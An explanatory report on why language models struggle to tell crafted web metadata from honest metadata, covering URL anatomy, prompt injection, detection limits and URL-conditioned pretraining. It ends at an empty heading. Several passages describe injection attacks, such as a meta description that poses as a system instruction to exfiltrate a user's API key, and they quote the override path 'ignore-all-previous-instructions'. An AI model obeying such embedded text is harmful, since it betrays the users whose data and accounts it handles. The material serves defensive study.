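# Language models' failure to tell legitimate metadata from crafted metadata

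## Metadata in a model's input and who can write it

Metadata is information that accompanies and describes a text, such as its web address, title, author, publisher or date. Language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, receive metadata with much of the text they read and use it as a clue to what the text is and how much to rely on it. People similarly look at a newspaper's name before believing a story in it.

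Much of a web page's metadata comes from whoever published the page, and some comes from whoever wrote a link to it. Either of them may have crafted it, meaning that they wrote it to change what a model believes or does, whether or not it is literally false. A shop that puts "official supplier" in the title of every page may well be an official supplier, but the title is crafted if the shop put those words there to win over AI shopping assistants. Whether a model can tell crafted metadata from honest metadata depends first on what metadata reaches the model and who could have written each piece.

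### How an assistant assembles its input

A model works from its context window. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, defines this as all the text a model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, before the model processes it. Each message and reply stays in the window as the conversation goes on, and tools such as web search also add their results.

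Suppose a user pastes a link to a news report and asks an assistant for a summary. The assistant's developer has already supplied a system prompt, instructions on how the assistant should behave. The assistant's software places the user's message after the system prompt, then fetches the page and adds its text, title and perhaps some other fields. The model writes its answer with all of this in its input.

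The model receives these pieces as one long string. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation for a widely used software library, shows how they are joined. In its example, the developer tells a chatbot to talk like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The library writes a marker for the developer's role, the instruction, a marker for the user's role, the question, and finally a marker that opens the assistant's turn, from which the model continues the string.

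These markers, called role tags, get their meaning from training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B are chat models built on the same base model but with different markers, and Hugging Face warns that either would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. If the software leaves out the last marker, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. A role tag is therefore a strong hint about who is speaking, but experiments are needed to measure how reliably models follow it.

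Older software can separate instructions from data more reliably than language models can. A programmer can send a database a command with blanks and supply the contents of the blanks separately, and the database will never run those contents as a command, whatever an attacker has typed. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with language models, which have no built-in division between data and instructions and only predict the next token from the text so far.

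The metadata a model receives depends on the product. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, each search result comes with an address, a title and a "page age" (when the site was last updated). The basic version of the tool loads every result into the context window, while newer versions let Claude write code to filter the results first. When Claude opens a page in full, it receives the address, title, text and time of retrieval, according to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*. The page's author writes the title but can't change the time of retrieval, which the tool writes. The two fields therefore deserve quite different degrees of trust, even though they appear in the same record.

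Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, call this mixing of system prompt, user message and web content in one window "context flattening". They also point out that some assistants fetch a page to build a preview as soon as its link appears in conversation, even if the user never asked for an analysis of the page. The page's metadata can then enter the window without the user having seen it.

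### The parts of a web address

Of all these fields the web address has the most complicated ownership. Take this one:

`https://news.example.org.pages.test/report?source=official#summary`

A page at the host `news.example.org.pages.test` belongs to the owner of `pages.test`, but someone who reads from left to right meets `news.example.org` first and may conclude that the page belongs to the news desk of example.org. The host is the part of a URL between the two slashes and the next single slash, and its names form a hierarchy that runs from right to left. The rightmost part is a public suffix, a name such as `com` or `co.uk` under which people can register domains; here it is `test`. The public suffix and the one label before it make up the registrable domain, `pages.test`, which someone must register and own. Everything further left is a subdomain. Kong, Peng and colleagues (2025) explain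 in *Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* that the owner of a domain can create any subdomain without registering it, so the owner of `pages.test` needs nobody's permission to put `news.example.org` in front of it.

| Part | In the example | Ordinary use | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Sets the method for fetching the page | The link's author, but it works only if the site supports it |
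| Subdomain | `news.example.org` | Separates the services or departments of a site | The domain's owner |
| Registrable domain | `pages.test` | Identifies the site | Whoever registers it first; a link's author can only choose which domain to point to |
| Path | `/report` | Identifies a page within the site | The domain's owner |
| Query parameter | `source=official` | Passes on a setting or a search term | The domain's owner and, usually, the link's author |
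| Fragment | `summary` | Points to a place on the page | Anyone who writes a link |

Counting two labels from the right gives the correct registrable domain here, but not always. web.dev, a reference site for web developers, gives `example.org.au` and `example.github.io` as registrable domains, because `org.au` and `github.io` are public suffixes. Software has to look up public suffixes in a published list.

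Programmers also write ordinary code that accepts crafted metadata as legitimate, even when the code only has to compare two strings. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, once decided whether a site was trustworthy by checking how its address began. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026), a vulnerability record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, `modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com` would have passed as the trusted site modelcontextprotocol.io, and the agent could have sent requests to an attacker's server without the user's consent. Version 1.0.111 fixed the flaw.

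Chromium's *Guidelines for URL Display*, written for browser developers, treats the subdomain, path, query and fragment as wholly under the website's control, and warns that a site may craft them to misrepresent its registrable domain. That concern suits a browser, where the site is the one that might deceive. When a model reads a link, whoever wrote it might also be trying to deceive, and that person may have no connection with the site.

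A site normally ignores a query parameter that it does not recognise, and Kong and colleagues note that adding one does not change which page the visitor gets. A stranger can therefore take the address of a genuine article on example.org, add `?status=retracted`, and circulate the link, which still opens the article. A model that receives the full address reads, next to a real domain name, a statement that the domain's owner never made.

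*URI Generic Syntax* (Berners-Lee, 2005), the technical standard for web addresses, describes the fragment as a way for whoever writes a link to point to part of a document, even where the document's owner has provided no such pointer. Microsoft's *URL Fragments and Redirects* (2011) explains that the browser removes the fragment before sending its request, so the server never receives it and only scripts running in the page can see it. The owner of an honest site therefore has no server record of misleading fragments that other people attach to its addresses, and cannot reject them there.

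Paths and subdomains are harder for an outsider to abuse, since an invented one usually leads to an error. But a model may judge a link before opening it, or without ever opening it, and it can read the address whether or not the link works.

The registrable domain is the most reliable part of the address, but it only establishes a name, and anyone can register a name that resembles a famous one. Kong and colleagues give the examples of `goegle.com` and a version of google.com in which one "o" is the identical-looking Cyrillic letter. Chromium relies on users to know that google.com has a legitimate organisation behind it and google-update.com does not.

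### Titles, descriptions, dates and publisher names

The remaining fields are simpler, because one party writes nearly all of them. A page's title appears in the browser tab and in search results. Its meta description is a short summary in the page's code that visitors do not normally see. Preview tags, the most common of which are Open Graph tags, supply the headline, text and picture that a chat application shows when someone shares a link. Other tags give a publisher and publication date. Whoever controls the page's code can put anything in these fields, and there is no registry for publisher names as there is for domains.

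Lan and colleagues assumed in their test that an attacker could freely write a page's title, meta description, preview tags, body text and link text, but could not change the user's message, the format of the tools or the model itself. They add that an attacker does not need to own the site, since a compromised advertising network or a page that accepts user posts may be enough.

A publication date in a page's code is the publisher's statement. A search service may repeat that date or work one out from its own visits to the page. A date based on visits is better evidence of when the text changed, but either kind can reach the model as a date with no source given.

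Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) studied AI systems that detect phishing sites. In *Clouding the Mirror*, they observe that users pay little attention to the end of a long page title and usually don't see the meta tags, while a model is likely to treat both as important context. An attacker can therefore use these fields to address the model without changing the visible page.

Removing all metadata before the model reads anything would discard a good deal of useful information. A parameter such as `lang=fr` can determine whether a site returns its French page or its English one, and Berners-Lee treats path and query together as the data that identifies a resource within a site. If two reports name different people as head of a ministry, their dates show which report is newer, and usually which to believe. A publisher's name helps separate a court's judgment from a law firm's commentary on it.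 Titles help a model choose which search results to open.

The registrable domain is also metadata. It is the only part of the example address that reveals the deception, so a model that ignored all metadata would be easier to fool with a page whose text claims to come from example.org.

Chromium recommends partial removal for human readers. When people have to decide whether to trust a site, it advises showing them only the site's scheme, host and port, because the rest of the address offers room for spoofing. A browser can hide the rest because it keeps the full address for its own use, but a model that has to open links, cite them and tell two pages of one site apart needs the full address.

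### False evidence, instructions and misplaced text

Crafted metadata can influence a model in three ways. The first is by serving as false evidence. The words `source=official` in an address, or a title that describes a phishing page as a university's training site, give the model a reason to trust the page but contain no instructions. A model that is deceived by them makes an error of judgement much like one a hurried person would make.

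Metadata can also carry an instruction. In an example from Lan and colleagues, a page's meta description contains text labeled an "important system instruction", which tells the assistant to verify its connection by sending the user's API key (a password for software) to the attacker's server. A visitor to the page would see only general information about a service. Web addresses can contain commands too, and Koide and colleagues give the example of the path `ignore-all-previous-instructions`.

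Software can also put someone else's text into the user's own message. Some assistants accept links with a prompt in a query parameter, and when someone follows such a link, the software fills the message box with that prompt. Once the user sends it, the model receives the link author's words under the user's role tag. Even a model that respected role tags perfectly would therefore attribute those words to the user.

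Prompt injection is the general name for attacks in which a model obeys, as an instruction, text that it should treat as data. Koide and colleagues follow the usual division into two forms:

- In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the instruction through the user interface, for instance by typing a request that a chatbot disregard its developer's rules.
- In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places the instruction in outside content, such as a web page or an email, and the model comes across it while working for someone else.

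Lan and colleagues distinguish an "implicit" form of indirect injection, in which the instruction arrives through automatic behaviour such as link previews, without the user asking for the content. Prefilled prompts are hard to classify as direct or indirect injection because the text comes in through the user's channel, as in a direct attack, but the user is the victim, as in an indirect one.

False evidence is not prompt injection in this strict sense, though the literature often classes it as such. Koide and colleagues include "legitimate pretexting", meaning false claims that a site is harmless, among their injection techniques, even though they define prompt injection as a model following an attacker's instructions. Kong and colleagues describe phrases such as "this is an official link" as semantic instructions, though these phrases contain no command. The looser usage obscures a difference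 that matters for filtering. A filter can search a web page for commands to an AI system, which rarely have a legitimate reason to be there. A claim to be a university's training site contains no command, and it would be true on a real university's training site.

### Authorship, integrity and truth

A reader can question who wrote a page, whether anyone has altered it since, or whether it is true. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

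If an assistant fetches the example page over a secure connection, it has good grounds to think that the text came from the server for pages.test and that nobody changed it on the way. It still does not know who at pages.test wrote the report or whether the report is accurate. Over plain `http`, even the origin is uncertain because, as Chromium points out, someone on the network could modify the page in transit. The assistant could then wrongly attribute the modified text to pages.test.

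Even when every connection is secure, a domain may not identify who wrote the content. Some domain owners serve other people's content under their own addresses. Chromium mentions this as a source of confusion and considers it mostly outside what a browser can guard against. Domains also change owners, so an address that belonged to a newspaper when someone wrote the link may belong to someone else by the time a model follows it. The content may also be unaltered but outdated. Anthropic notes that its fetch tool stores copies of pages and may return an older version than the one now at the address.

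Knowing who published a statement and that it arrived unaltered does not establish that it is true. A company can publish a false statement on its own site and deliver it intact. An anonymous, badly retyped copy of a document may still be accurate in everything that matters. A reader who sees `source=official` may take the claim of authorship as evidence of truth. On pages.test, those words would be poor evidence even of authorship, because the source may be vouching for itself or a stranger may have typed them at the end of a link.

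## Theory: when crafted metadata can be told from honest metadata

The more often a phrase such as `source=official` appears on reliable documents compared with unreliable ones, the stronger the evidence it provides that a document is reliable. Forgers can weaken that evidence by adding the phrase to unreliable documents. Probability theory describes this effect and what a reader would need to tell crafted metadata from honest metadata.

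### A cue as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, is easiest to use with odds. A reader estimates the odds that a document is reliable before seeing the cue, then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the share of reliable documents that carry the cue divided by the share of unreliable documents that carry it.

Suppose reliable and unreliable documents are equally common, and a publisher's name appears on 90% of the reliable ones and 10% of the unreliable ones. Among 100 documents of each kind, 90 reliable and 10 unreliable ones carry the name, so a document that carries it has a 90% probability of being reliable. Equivalently, the likelihood ratio is 9, which turns even odds into odds of 9 to 1.

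Suppose forgers notice that the name works and put it on 60% of the unreliable documents. Then 150 documents carry it, of which 90 are reliable, so the probability that a document with the name is reliable falls to 60%. If the forgers reach 90%, the name carries no information about reliability.

| Unreliable documents with the cue | Chance a document with the cue is reliable | Chance a document without it is reliable |
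|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

The honest publishers behave identically in all three rows. If a model learns the first row's figures from older text and is then used on a web that matches the second row, it will be 90% confident when it should be 60% confident. The probability also depends on the starting odds, so if one document in ten is reliable, even the unforged cue raises it to only 50%.

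### The limit of reading alone

Even a reader who uses every cue in the text cannot always tell crafted text from honest text. *SecInfer* (2025), a paper on a defence against prompt injection, gives the example of a model that has to label a film review as positive or negative. An attacker who wants the answer "negative" extends "I like this movie" with a complaint about its weak storyline. The altered review contains no command, and a disappointed viewer could have written the same words. A detector that receives only the text must therefore treat both authors alike. A larger model or more training would not help, because the text lacks the information needed to tell them apart.

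Honest and crafted processes usually produce some of the same strings, but at different rates. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two processes differ. It is the largest difference, over all sets of strings, between the probability that the honest process produces a string in the set and the probability that the crafted process does. TV is 0 if the two processes are identical and 1 if they never produce the same string. When honest and crafted texts are equally common, the best possible accuracy of telling them apart is (1 + TV)/2.

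Here is a small invented example, in which shops use only three page titles:

| Title | Honest pages | Crafted pages |
|---|---|---|
| Official store | 60% | 50% |
| Home | 40% | 10% |
| Official store, verified for AI assistants | 0% | 40% |

The third title gives the largest difference, so TV is 0.4 and the best possible accuracy is 70%. A detector achieves this by choosing the more likely source for each title. It accepts the first two and rejects the third, so it is right about every honest page and 40% of the crafted ones. If a forger drops the third title and copies the honest proportions, TV falls to 0 and the best possible accuracy falls to 50%.

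Researchers first applied this bound to language models in work on detecting AI-written text. According to *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), when TV is below 0.2, even the best detector has less than a 70% chance of ranking a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human one. In the version given by *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), the share of AI texts that a detector catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. In the example of the shops, a detector that is allowed to flag only 1% of honest pages can therefore catch at most 41% of crafted ones.

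False positives matter a lot because most pages are harmless. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) warns that injection detectors need an extremely low false positive rate to be useful. If one page in a thousand is crafted, a detector that catches every crafted page but flags 1% of the others raises about ten false alarms for each crafted page it catches.

More text can help. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains that extra text never makes the best possible classifier worse, and *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that any difference between two sources, however small, becomes detectable with enough independent samples. The number needed grows roughly as 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the sources, so a TV of 0.1 calls for about a hundred. This helps someone judging a large collection of pages by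 many authors. It helps much less with a single title, or with a hundred pages that one forger made from one template, because those pages are not independent.

### Formal limits on preventing prompt injection

Three papers from 2026 prove limits that apply directly to language models, each under different assumptions. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) is the most relevant to crafted metadata. In one of its examples, the sender of an email asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it, which may or may not be true.

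If an AI agent observes the same thing whether a claim comes from a fraudster or an honest employee, it must pay both with the same probability, p. It wrongly refuses the honest employee with probability 1 − p, so the probabilities of the two errors always add up to 1, and the agent can be certain of never paying the fraudster only if it never pays the honest employee.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem applies only when such a pair of cases exists, and it does not establish that one exists in every deployment. A trusted check with the department head would remove the tie. They expect such ties to become more common as agents work with less supervision, but they do not prove this.

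Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask whether a model can tell from its internal state which text came from the trusted developer and which from outside. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, using the same conversion for instructions and data, so the word "you" gets the same numbers whoever wrote it. The lowest possible error in identifying the source is (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of the two kinds of text. This error is above zero whenever the distributions overlap.

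In deeper layers, each token's numbers also reflect its context, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there instead of proving it. They support the assumption with measurements on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which the two kinds of text partly separated in the middle layers but never completely. An error above zero may still be very small, and the theorem does not give its size for any actual product.

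The result does not cover systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, systems that attach a source marker to each token which outside text cannot alter, or systems in which a separate program decides what the model may do. Pant and colleagues do not count ordinary role tags as source markers of this kind, because an attacker can include the same tokens in a web page. Software can strip these tokens out, but only if its developers have included that step. Even a perfect marker would not solve the problem of crafted metadata, because it would show only that a title came from a web page, which is equally true of honest and crafted titles.

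Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study filters that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. They prove that no filter can have all of these properties:

- It is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It makes every output safe.

The proof gives each prompt a danger score and calls the prompt safe if its score is below a threshold. The filter must leave every safe prompt unchanged. Because the filter is continuous and safe prompts can come arbitrarily close to the threshold, it must also leave unchanged some prompt exactly on the threshold, which by definition is not safe. A computer has checked the proof.

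The argument's assumptions limit where it applies in practice. It requires a space of prompts with no gaps, but text consists of separate tokens, and many real filters reject suspicious inputs. Bhatt and colleagues state that their theorems do not cover blocklists, classifiers that reject prompts, filters on the model's output, human review or changes to the model's training. They also prove a version for finite sets of prompts, but it shows only that a filter that makes everything safe must turn some different inputs into the same output, as a filter that blanks out hostile page titles does by design.

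### Ways to break the tie

All these limits depend on honest and crafted cases looking alike to whoever has to judge them. A defender therefore needs evidence that differs between the two and that a forger cannot easily copy. In principle, it can come from any of the following:

- **A costly cue.** The cue costs a forger more than the deception is worth, but an honest publisher can afford it.
- **A channel the attacker does not control.** The time of retrieval recorded by an assistant's own software is one example. A phone call to the department head, on a number that did not come from the email, is another.
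- **A secret key.** The publisher uses the key to compute a code from the text, and someone without the key has almost no chance of producing a valid code. Digital signatures work this way.
- **Independent evidence.** The reader compares the claim with a source that the attacker did not write.

A secret key only helps if ordinary software does the checking. Some detectors instead hide a secret in a language model's input and use it to recognise injected instructions. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) describes how attackers can optimise their text to extract such a secret or bypass the detector. Even when ordinary software does the checking, a valid code is only evidence of who wrote the metadata, which could still be false.

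Under Bayes' rule, a reader can multiply the likelihood ratios of two cues only if they are independent. In the earlier example, forgers had reduced the publisher's name to a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If a second, independent cue has a ratio of 9, even odds become 13.5 to 1, or a probability of about 93%. If one person wrote both cues, the second may add nothing.

### Costly signals

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when a cue that people can choose to acquire will remain informative. In his example, an employer cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them. Some are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. Education does not make anyone more productive, but y units of it cost the more productive applicants y/2 and the others y. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

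Reaching the required education level, y*, raises any worker's pay by 1. The less productive workers would spend y* to reach it, so they don't if y* is greater than 1. The more productive workers would spend y*/2, so they do if y* is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, and the employer's belief that education indicates productivity is correct. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

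A cue must therefore be harder to produce for the people it is meant to exclude than for everyone else. Anyone can type `source=official` with almost no effort. Registering a domain costs money, but a fraudster and an honest shop pay the same fee. A long record at one address comes closer to meeting Spence's condition, because an honest shop builds one up by staying in business, while a fraudster whose sites keep getting blocked has to start again each time. But a fraudster may be able to buy an old domain or break into one.

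The name `example.org` itself works differently: it is evidence because of who controls it, not because of what it cost.

### Classifiers that people try to satisfy

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, asked how to design a classifier when people will change their features to get the result they want. Their opening example is the number of books in a household, which correlates strongly with children's success at school. If a school used this number to choose pupils, parents could raise it by buying books that nobody reads.

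They model this as a game between two players. Jury publishes a classification rule, and Contestant then alters his features if acceptance is worth more to him than the change costs. Jury wants to classify people by their original features, so she has to anticipate the changes. Suppose the school wants households with at least 50 books, and parents will buy up to 30 more to gain a place. It should require 80, which a household that began with 50 can reach and one that began with 49 cannot. Some deserving families will then have to buy books they don't need.

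Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods that come arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy when costs have a simple structure, such as when going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. They proved that for costs in general, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable. Their approach also beat a standard classifier on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, even when there was only a little gaming and their estimates of the spammers' costs were far off.

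The later paper *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) considers cases where one person's manipulation can affect others, as when websites compete for the same places in search results. It shows that a classifier can still be trained to handle them, under certain assumptions about how the manipulations interact.

A stricter threshold doesn't help when people can change metadata freely. Someone who can claim one award in a title can just as easily claim five, so the classifier can be no more accurate than it would be without looking at titles. For such metadata, strategic classification leads to the same conclusion as Spence's model.

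### Traces that real attackers leave

The TV bound allows for a forger who copies honest text perfectly, but many real attackers don't try to, or can't. Hardt and colleagues point out that a spammer whose message links to malware cannot remove the link without defeating the message's purpose. Similarly, a phishing page needs somewhere for the victim to enter a password.

Injected commands are often easy to recognise. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for known injection patterns and found real cases. It treats its count as a lower bound because the search can miss disguised, non-English and previously unseen attacks. *PIShield* (2025) describes a detector that reads a model's internal state. In its developers' tests, the detector recognised a wide range of injections, including some designed to evade it, but it can also flag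 harmless instructions that belong in a document.

That last problem is partly one of definition. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) notes that the same string may be malicious in one application and benign in another. False evidence is an even harder problem. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave two injection classifiers pairs of emails that differed in a single clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the user's assistant already had permission to reply. The classifiers did little better than chance. They saw only the email, and the claim would have been true at a company that gave assistants that permission.

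The value of imperfect detection depends on how often an attacker can try. A detector that stops 90% of attacks is valuable if each attempt requires a new domain or risks exposure. If the attacker can retry without either constraint, and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of at least one success.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

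Another approach is to accept that the model will sometimes be wrong, and to limit the damage. The idea is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics, and users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, destroying the billing information.

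The compiler was a "confused deputy" because it had authority from both the user and the company and could not specify which it was using. Hardy considered having it check file names, but some users had legitimate reasons to write to that directory, and the billing file was not the only sensitive one there. He preferred to use capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The user would have to supply a capability for the output file, and could not supply one for the billing file without having access to it, so nobody would need to detect that the request was malicious.

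Lan and colleagues apply the same idea to assistants that read page titles and descriptions. The assistant has the user's authority to send network requests, and an attacker can craft a description that gets the assistant to use that authority for the attacker. Here the confusion is over what the user intended, which is harder to express as a permission than access to a particular file.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves what one such restriction can achieve. In its simplest example, Alice asks an agent that knows her account number to summarise an email. The email contains an instruction to fetch an address on the attacker's site with the account number in the query. Dongol adds a "fence", which withdraws the agent's ability to fetch pages as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. The model may still attempt the request, but separate software refuses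 it.

Dongol defines security by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn nothing more from it than from the imaginary one. His computer-checked proof shows that the fence makes the agent secure if, by the time of the first untrusted read, it has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could use. If the fence acts later, an injected request can get through first.

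The proof requires trusted software to carry out a plan fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted. Each injection may trigger only one tool call, and when the model follows an injection cannot depend on the secrets. The proof also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their exact timing. Dongol explicitly excludes agents that choose their next step as they go, as many current agents do.

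Once the fence has removed an agent's ability to send messages, the agent cannot answer the email it has just read, even if the email is genuine. The theorem also covers only leaks of private data, not mistaken beliefs. If a crafted title convinces the fenced agent that a phishing site is a university's training page, the agent can still recommend the site to Alice in its summary.

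## Training experiments: how models learn to use metadata

Language models acquire most of their knowledge of text in pretraining, when they learn to predict each token in a very large collection of documents from the tokens before it. Whether they learn to use web addresses and other metadata depends on whether the metadata makes prediction easier. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this by training pairs of models on the same text, one with metadata at the start of each document and one without. Others have planted markers in the smaller datasets used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a pretrained model to a task.

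### Why an address makes text easier to predict

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss for that step is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident correct prediction costs little and a confident wrong one costs a lot. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the total. With metadata M in front of a document of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the total is:

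L = −Σ log P(xₜ | M, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The sum usually covers only the document's own tokens, so the model can use the metadata to predict them but does not have to predict the metadata itself.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, give the example of web pages about Tim Cook of Apple, which range from a joke ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") to a biography. Suppose a model that has read only the word "Tim" gives "Cook" a probability of 20%, for a loss of 1.6. If putting an encyclopedia's web address at the top of the page raises the probability to 80%, the loss falls to 0.2. The address gives the model a clue to the page's topic, style and quality before it reads the text. It should help less further down the page, because the text soon reveals the same things.

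Pretraining contains hardly any cases in which a model could lower its loss by checking whether an address and a text belong together. Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, and the crawler records the address it fetched each page from. A site's owner may have chosen a misleading name, but the page really was at that address. Once the model is in use, however, anyone who writes a prompt or a link can supply the address.

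### Pretraining with addresses

Gao and colleagues put a line such as `URL: en.wikipedia.org` before each document for the first 90% of training. For the last 10%, which they call the "cooldown", they used plain text so that the model would also work without URLs. Their main model had 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text. It averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on the same amount of plain text. A model trained only on plain text needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%, so adding URLs reduced the data needed by a third.

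Models of all four sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, improved by 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, but when they repeated the last tenth of one ordinary run with different data, the average score varied by about 0.1 points. The one-point gain is therefore probably real, although this check did not cover variation from earlier in training.

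The cooldown was essential because a model trained with an address on every document came to depend on it. That model scored 50.3% when tested without addresses, more than five points below the ordinary model.

Another version replaced each site's address with a random string, so all pages from one site might begin with `7dsjuj3a-olp0`. The model again averaged 56.7%. A marker that groups pages from the same source is therefore enough to save data, even if the marker has no meaning. Keeping only the ending of the address, such as `org`, gave 56.2%, and short topic descriptions written by another model gave 56.6%.

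Gao and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The model may learn to prioritise documents from useful sources, or the grouping may simply help it organise what it reads, without teaching it which groups are good. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would mean that the model learns which sources to rely on.

### Steering a finished model with real and invented addresses

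Putting a web address at the start of a prompt can change how well a model answers. Gao and colleagues asked their model the same questions with and without the address of a real site, giving it no solved examples. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 54.7% without an address, 60.9% with `www.factmonster.com`, a trivia site, and 53.6% with `boards.4chan.org`, a forum known for offensive posts.

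They also had models write 4,096 passages freely and scored them with an automatic toxicity detector. Starting from `en.wikipedia.org` made the passages less toxic, and the effect was larger in the model that had trained with addresses. The effect also appeared in the ordinary model, whose training documents didn't start with an address, probably because it had learned the association from the many addresses within web pages.

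For crafted metadata, the most relevant test used addresses that Gao and colleagues made up. They wrote one to suit each of the ten tests, without trying out alternatives. The average of the model trained with addresses rose from 56.7% to 57.2%, while the ordinary model's barely moved, from 55.7% to 55.8%. Individual results varied:

| Test | Invented address | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
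| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | `www.factquizmaster.com` | 51.2% | 51.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | `www.factcheckfun.com` | 38.5% | 40.1% |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | `www.sciencestudyquiz.com` | 75.7% | 74.2% |

The paper's introduction attributes a six-point gain on commonsense questions to `factquizmaster.com`, but the detailed results show that gain for the real site factmonster.com. The evidence therefore shows a small average effect for invented addresses.

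Even a small effect shows that a site's name can influence the model when the site does not exist. The model has learned what kind of text tends to follow names that contain "fact" or "quiz", and it applies this to a name that was not in its training data, without looking the site up. A forger who invents a suitable name can exploit associations the model learned from legitimate sites with similar names. Random strings should be much harder to exploit, because a newly invented string would resemble nothing in the training data.

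### Which metadata helps

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared full web addresses with two other kinds of label: a score for educational quality, from 0 to 5, and a topic paired with a format, such as a news article or a tutorial, with 576 possible pairs. The models had 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on up to 100 billion tokens, with labels on 90% of the text throughout training.

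A model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Quality scores and topic labels did not speed up training, and combining addresses with quality scores cancelled the benefit of the addresses.

The advantage appeared only in "five-shot" tests, in which five solved examples precede each question. In these tests, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8%, against 46.7% for the ordinary one. Without the examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. Fan and colleagues also tried Gao's recipe with its separate cooldown and found no gain over ordinary training. They suggest that differences in the data, the model or the testing software may be responsible. Two groups have found that addresses help, but the benefit seems to depend on details of the set-up.

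Labels that did not speed up training could still steer the finished model. Putting `Quality Score: 5` before the test questions raised the average test score of the model trained with those labels from 46.6% to 47.0%, and suitable topic labels raised another model's average from 46.7% to 47.5%. A classifier had assigned the quality scores in training after examining each document, but at test time the experimenters typed in the highest score themselves.

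A label's influence is also adjustable. Software can calculate the model's scores for each possible next token twice, with and without the label, and then combine them:

score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

When γ is 0, the model ignores the label, and when γ is 1, the label has its normal influence. Fan and colleagues mostly used 1.5, which amplifies that influence. They found topic and format labels effective for steering the model this way. A developer who used the method with labels taken from web pages would also amplify the influence of false labels.

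A follow-up from the same laboratory, by Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, revised the finding that only addresses speed up training. The earlier quality scores had taken just three values in the dataset. When the new study used scores from 25 to 50, they saved as much data as addresses did. More detailed topic labels saved about half as much. The study also split each address into its parts:

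| Text at the head of each document | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7% |
| Full address | 47.7% |
| Scheme only (`https://`) | 46.6% |
| Host only (`en.wikipedia.org`) | 47.2% |
| Everything after the host (`/wiki/Metadata`) | 46.9% |
| Coarse quality score | 46.6% |
| Detailed quality score | 47.3% |
| Coarse topic label | 46.7% |
| Detailed topic label | 47.3% |

The host helped more than the rest of the address, but the full address did best, so the parts seem to carry different information. Some of these differences are only a few tenths of a point, and the ranking could change in another set-up. Much of the models' attention, the mechanism by which they weigh earlier tokens, went to `https://`, which did not help at all. Attention is therefore a poor guide to which part of an address affects performance.

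The address reduced the training loss more visibly than any other label. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues attribute this to copying. The end of an address often summarizes the page, so a model can predict some of the page's words by copying them from the address. A model that has learned to do this will predict content that matches the address. The end of the address is also where a stranger can most easily add words to a working link, for example in a query parameter.

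### When a label replaces inference from the text

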